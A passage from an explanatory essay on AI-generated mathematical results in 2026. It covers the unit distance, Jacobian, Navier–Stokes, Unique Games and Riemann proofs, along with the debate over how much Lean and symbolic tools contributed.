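In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. If the spacing is 1/5, a move of 3/5 across and 4/5 up also covers a distance of 1, because 3² + 4² = 5². Nearly every point then has 12 such neighbours, which makes about 6n pairs. Erdős chose spacings that allow more such moves as n grows, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

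In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved this conjecture. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n raised to a fixed power greater than 1. For Erdős's grids, that power falls towards 1 as n increases. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted on the site Live in the Future, said a solver needed a lot of time, the willingness to bet that Erdős was wrong, the idea of moving Erdős's construction to more general number systems, and enough advanced number theory to make it work. Bloom thought the model had all four, and credited its patience and wide technical knowledge. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called it the first result produced autonomously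 by an AI that he found "exciting in itself".

Most AI results at that time were less original. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, wrote the same month that the systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. The unit distance proof is still strong evidence for Hinton's side, because people accepted it without using a proof checker. However, OpenAI may have used symbolic programs to train the model, which would weaken this evidence.

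### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y) slides points sideways, and the map from (x, y) to (x − y², y) slides them back. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches area or volume near each point. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* explains that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space around a point. The conjecture was that every polynomial map with such a determinant has a polynomial map that reverses it.

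In July 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map that nothing can reverse. In one form, it sends (x, y, z) to (A, B, C), where

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Checking it takes two calculations. The first is the determinant of the 3 × 3 table of the formulas' partial derivatives with respect to x, y and z. Every term that contains x, y or z cancels, leaving −2, so the map meets the conjecture's condition.

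The second calculation applies the map to three points:

| Starting point | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, −16) | −16 + 16 = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 5) | 0 | −1 + 3 = 2 | 2 + 3 − 5 = 0 |
| (−1, 2, 8) | −8 + 8 = 0 | 2 − 24 + 24 = 2 | −2 − 6 + 8 = 0 |

All three points map to (0, 2, 0). An inverse could send (0, 2, 0) back to only one of them, so the map has no inverse and the conjecture is false. Fortune (2026) also reports that Alpöge's map has a constant determinant of −2 and sends the three points to the same place.

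A little algebra also explains why points collide. If x is not 0, the number t = y + 1/x always satisfies

Ct³ − 2t² + Bt − 2A = 0.

A cubic equation can have three solutions, and each simple solution gives a different starting point for the same A, B and C. (In the example C is 0, so the equation gives only two starting points, and the third has x = 0.)

As with the greatest common divisor, the answer here is hard to find but quick to prove, so proof checkers added little certainty. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the map in the proof checker Isabelle, and others did so in Lean on the day of the announcement. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that the AI combined learned intuition with an extensive computer search. If so, a symbolic program may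 have contributed to the discovery, although the check did not require one.

### Are networks mainly good at counterexamples?

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published a "selection" of ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers responded with a blog post, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, which mentions two of them. One is the first construction of a non-sofic group, which settled a major problem in group theory.

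The other concerns a colouring puzzle. If a line joins every pair of points and each line has one of k colours, then with enough points some triangle must have three sides of the same colour. With two colours, six points are enough. OpenAI's model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially as k increases. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime.

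Both results depend on a construction, one of a strange group and the other of colourings without one-coloured triangles. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* explains why this could suit an AI system. A counterexample is a single object, so a solver can keep guessing until a guess works, whereas a proof has to cover every case. But the article also quotes Gowers's view that language models "can find proofs of difficult statements as well".

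Schneier on Security divides the AI results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Human mathematicians also make many of their advances by applying known techniques to new problems, so placing a result in the second category is not much of a criticism. Later results fit this division less well.

### Navier–Stokes in prose and in Lean

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid and shows that the fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time.

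The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) gives the number of AI agents as 10,000. An OpenAI timeline quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates their result to 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

It is disputed how much the agents relied on other people's work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had studied related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its attempt only after information about this work had reached it. OpenAI says it was responding to rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*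 dates the start of the model's training to 28 August. Buckmaster asked whether that training had used the drafts he had put into Codex, and says he got no answer. OpenAI has since denied seeing the work, and says his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

Alpöge and Buckmaster released their own result on 8 September, for related equations that also include an outside force. Tao (2026) explains that it extends a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The method starts with a flow and repeatedly adds small, fast ripples. The slower parts of the flow amplify each set of ripples until it dominates, and then the next set is added. Tao says that the proof contains significant AI input, but its basic strategy came from people. According to Willison's summary, OpenAI's team was using a similar approach. If so, the agents completed an existing strategy,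 which nobody had managed to do for this problem.

The Lean version does not show that OpenAI's written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the two differ. One estimate in the written proof controls m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5 and sums a different series. Another estimate has a different formula and proof in Lean.

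In a much simpler example, a user gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean certified the theorem even though the user's argument was wrong.

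Bastounis and colleagues prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Their result covers every possible text, so it doesn't rule out comparing a single paper with its Lean version, as they did themselves. They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error.

### Unique Games and 371 other results

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns long lists of equations such as a − b = 3, where numbers wrap around as on a clock with many hours. If some choice of values satisfies every equation, a program can find one easily, because guessing one value determines the values connected to it. Khot conjectured that if the best choice satisfies only 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies even 1% can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The conjecture implies that for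 many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is just as hard.

OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that it came with a Lean proof, but that apparently nobody yet understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper "horribly written" and impossible to read without help from AI. She also told him that the proof introduces a completely new kind of code, which she called "some alien craziness". This is one expert's first impression, but it counts against the idea that neural networks only recombine known techniques.

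After hearing rumours of an AI proof, three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

The proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released that day. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The agents therefore needed little human guidance, at least while they were working. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing power at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

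Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the whole release in *On mass-produced math*. Only 78 of the results (21%) were counterexamples, so two months after Gowers's post the typical result was a general proof. About 42% had a complete Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

### The Riemann hypothesis

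The pattern in the primes that lasts beyond 10¹⁹ and then fails depends on the waves in Riemann's formula. Each wave comes from a zero of the zeta function, an input for which the function equals 0. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that produce waves lie on one line, which would keep the waves as small as possible. The gap between π(x) and li(x) would then always be less than (√x ln x)/(8π) for x above 2,657. When x is a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million, and the actual gap is 38,263.

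Mathematicians had long known that these zeros are less than 1/2 away from the line. AI had reduced that limit to 3/8 before the full proof, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic also described an attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a related result. Anthropic mathematicians Alpöge and Ralph Furman examined that work.

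Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026. It covers the Riemann Hypothesis and a generalised version of it in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, there is no accompanying paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres also notes that Alpöge, an expert in number theory, had guided Claude for months, whereas most of the October results came from single prompts. Alpöge says Claude was far ahead of him near the end.

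Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them in turn:

1. Does the formal statement mean what it should? Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
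3. Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Could it exploit a bug in Lean? Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can never accept a false proof, if standard set theory is sound.

The last answer is important because people had found bugs in Lean's kernel only four months earlier. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and also found no errors. On 25 November a version of 76,000 lines appeared, more than 200 times shorter than the first, and it passed Rubinstein's checks too. The theorem therefore needs far less argument than the length of the first version suggests.

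Understanding the Riemann proof is taking longer. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results from that day by how well people have "digested" them. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, comes first because people can read it. A proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force comes second because its strategy is clear but the paper needs more work. The Riemann proof comes last. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of several modern theories. Rubinstein's draft guide to it is 265 pages long and still depends on 13 intermediate claims that it does not prove. De Toffoli and Duede's view that a proof should give people insight is most relevant to this case.

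Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Programs can calculate the determinants of large tables efficiently, but the conjecture was that no efficient method using only addition and multiplication can calculate permanents. The release of both proofs on the same day suggests that more than one model has these abilities.

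### What a checker finds that readers miss

AI systems have also translated long human proofs into formal ones. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, formalised the human proof of about 15,000 pages in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

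Experts had read and used these arguments for decades without correcting those errors. They were still right about the theorem, and the structure of the proof held up. In this case, people supplied the ideas, neural networks translated the proof, and a symbolic program found the gaps.

AI systems can also find mistakes in proofs written in ordinary prose. Torres describes a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months before it went online, on the same day as Alpöge's proof. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. Experts still need to check these reports, because a model can be wrong about an error.

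### Two readings of the same results

One argument for Hinton's view is that the networks found the ideas and Lean only checked them. The unit distance proof fits this reading well because people reviewed it. According to OpenAI's timeline, the Navier–Stokes agents reached their result before the Lean version existed. More than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof when Leech and colleagues counted them.

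Belle and Marcus would consider a language model that uses Lean to be a hybrid, and one argument for their view is that these results count only because a symbolic program certified them. This argument is most convincing for the Riemann hypothesis, because even one mistake per million lines would leave about 17 mistakes in the whole proof, and no team of referees could have found them in 250,000 pages of prose. Claude probably also used Lean's error messages to correct its work along the way, in which case Lean helped produce the proof as well as check it.

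Both sides can welcome the final check by Lean, but they disagree about whether the networks needed symbolic feedback to produce the ideas for the proofs. The published results rarely show when a network received such feedback.

A few days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Mathematicians value the equations largely for the methods they hope to invent while studying them. On this view, if nobody learns from a proof, it makes little difference whether a neural network or a neural-symbolic hybrid found it. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote Buckmaster comparing the Navier–Stokes result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov.

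### Missing evidence

Companies usually publicise their successes, which makes it hard to calculate a success rate. theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten results in August, but this is poor evidence. The October release provided better evidence. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and considered 63% of the 372 published results to be full solutions. The model therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried, by OpenAI's count. This rate would be remarkable for a mathematician, although the model did not fully solve most of the problems.

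The methods are also partly secret. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had released its prompts for only ten of the 372 results, along with short summaries of the model's reasoning. The model was not publicly available, so outsiders could not repeat the work or learn whether the model had been trained with Lean.

A new test, described in Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, avoids selective reporting. It consists of 68 significant problems posed by Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them in advance, and every AI system gets a fixed budget, so failures count as well as successes. But the problems are written in Lean, so the test does not measure what a network can do in prose alone. No company has published a comparison of the same model with and without Lean for any of the major results.
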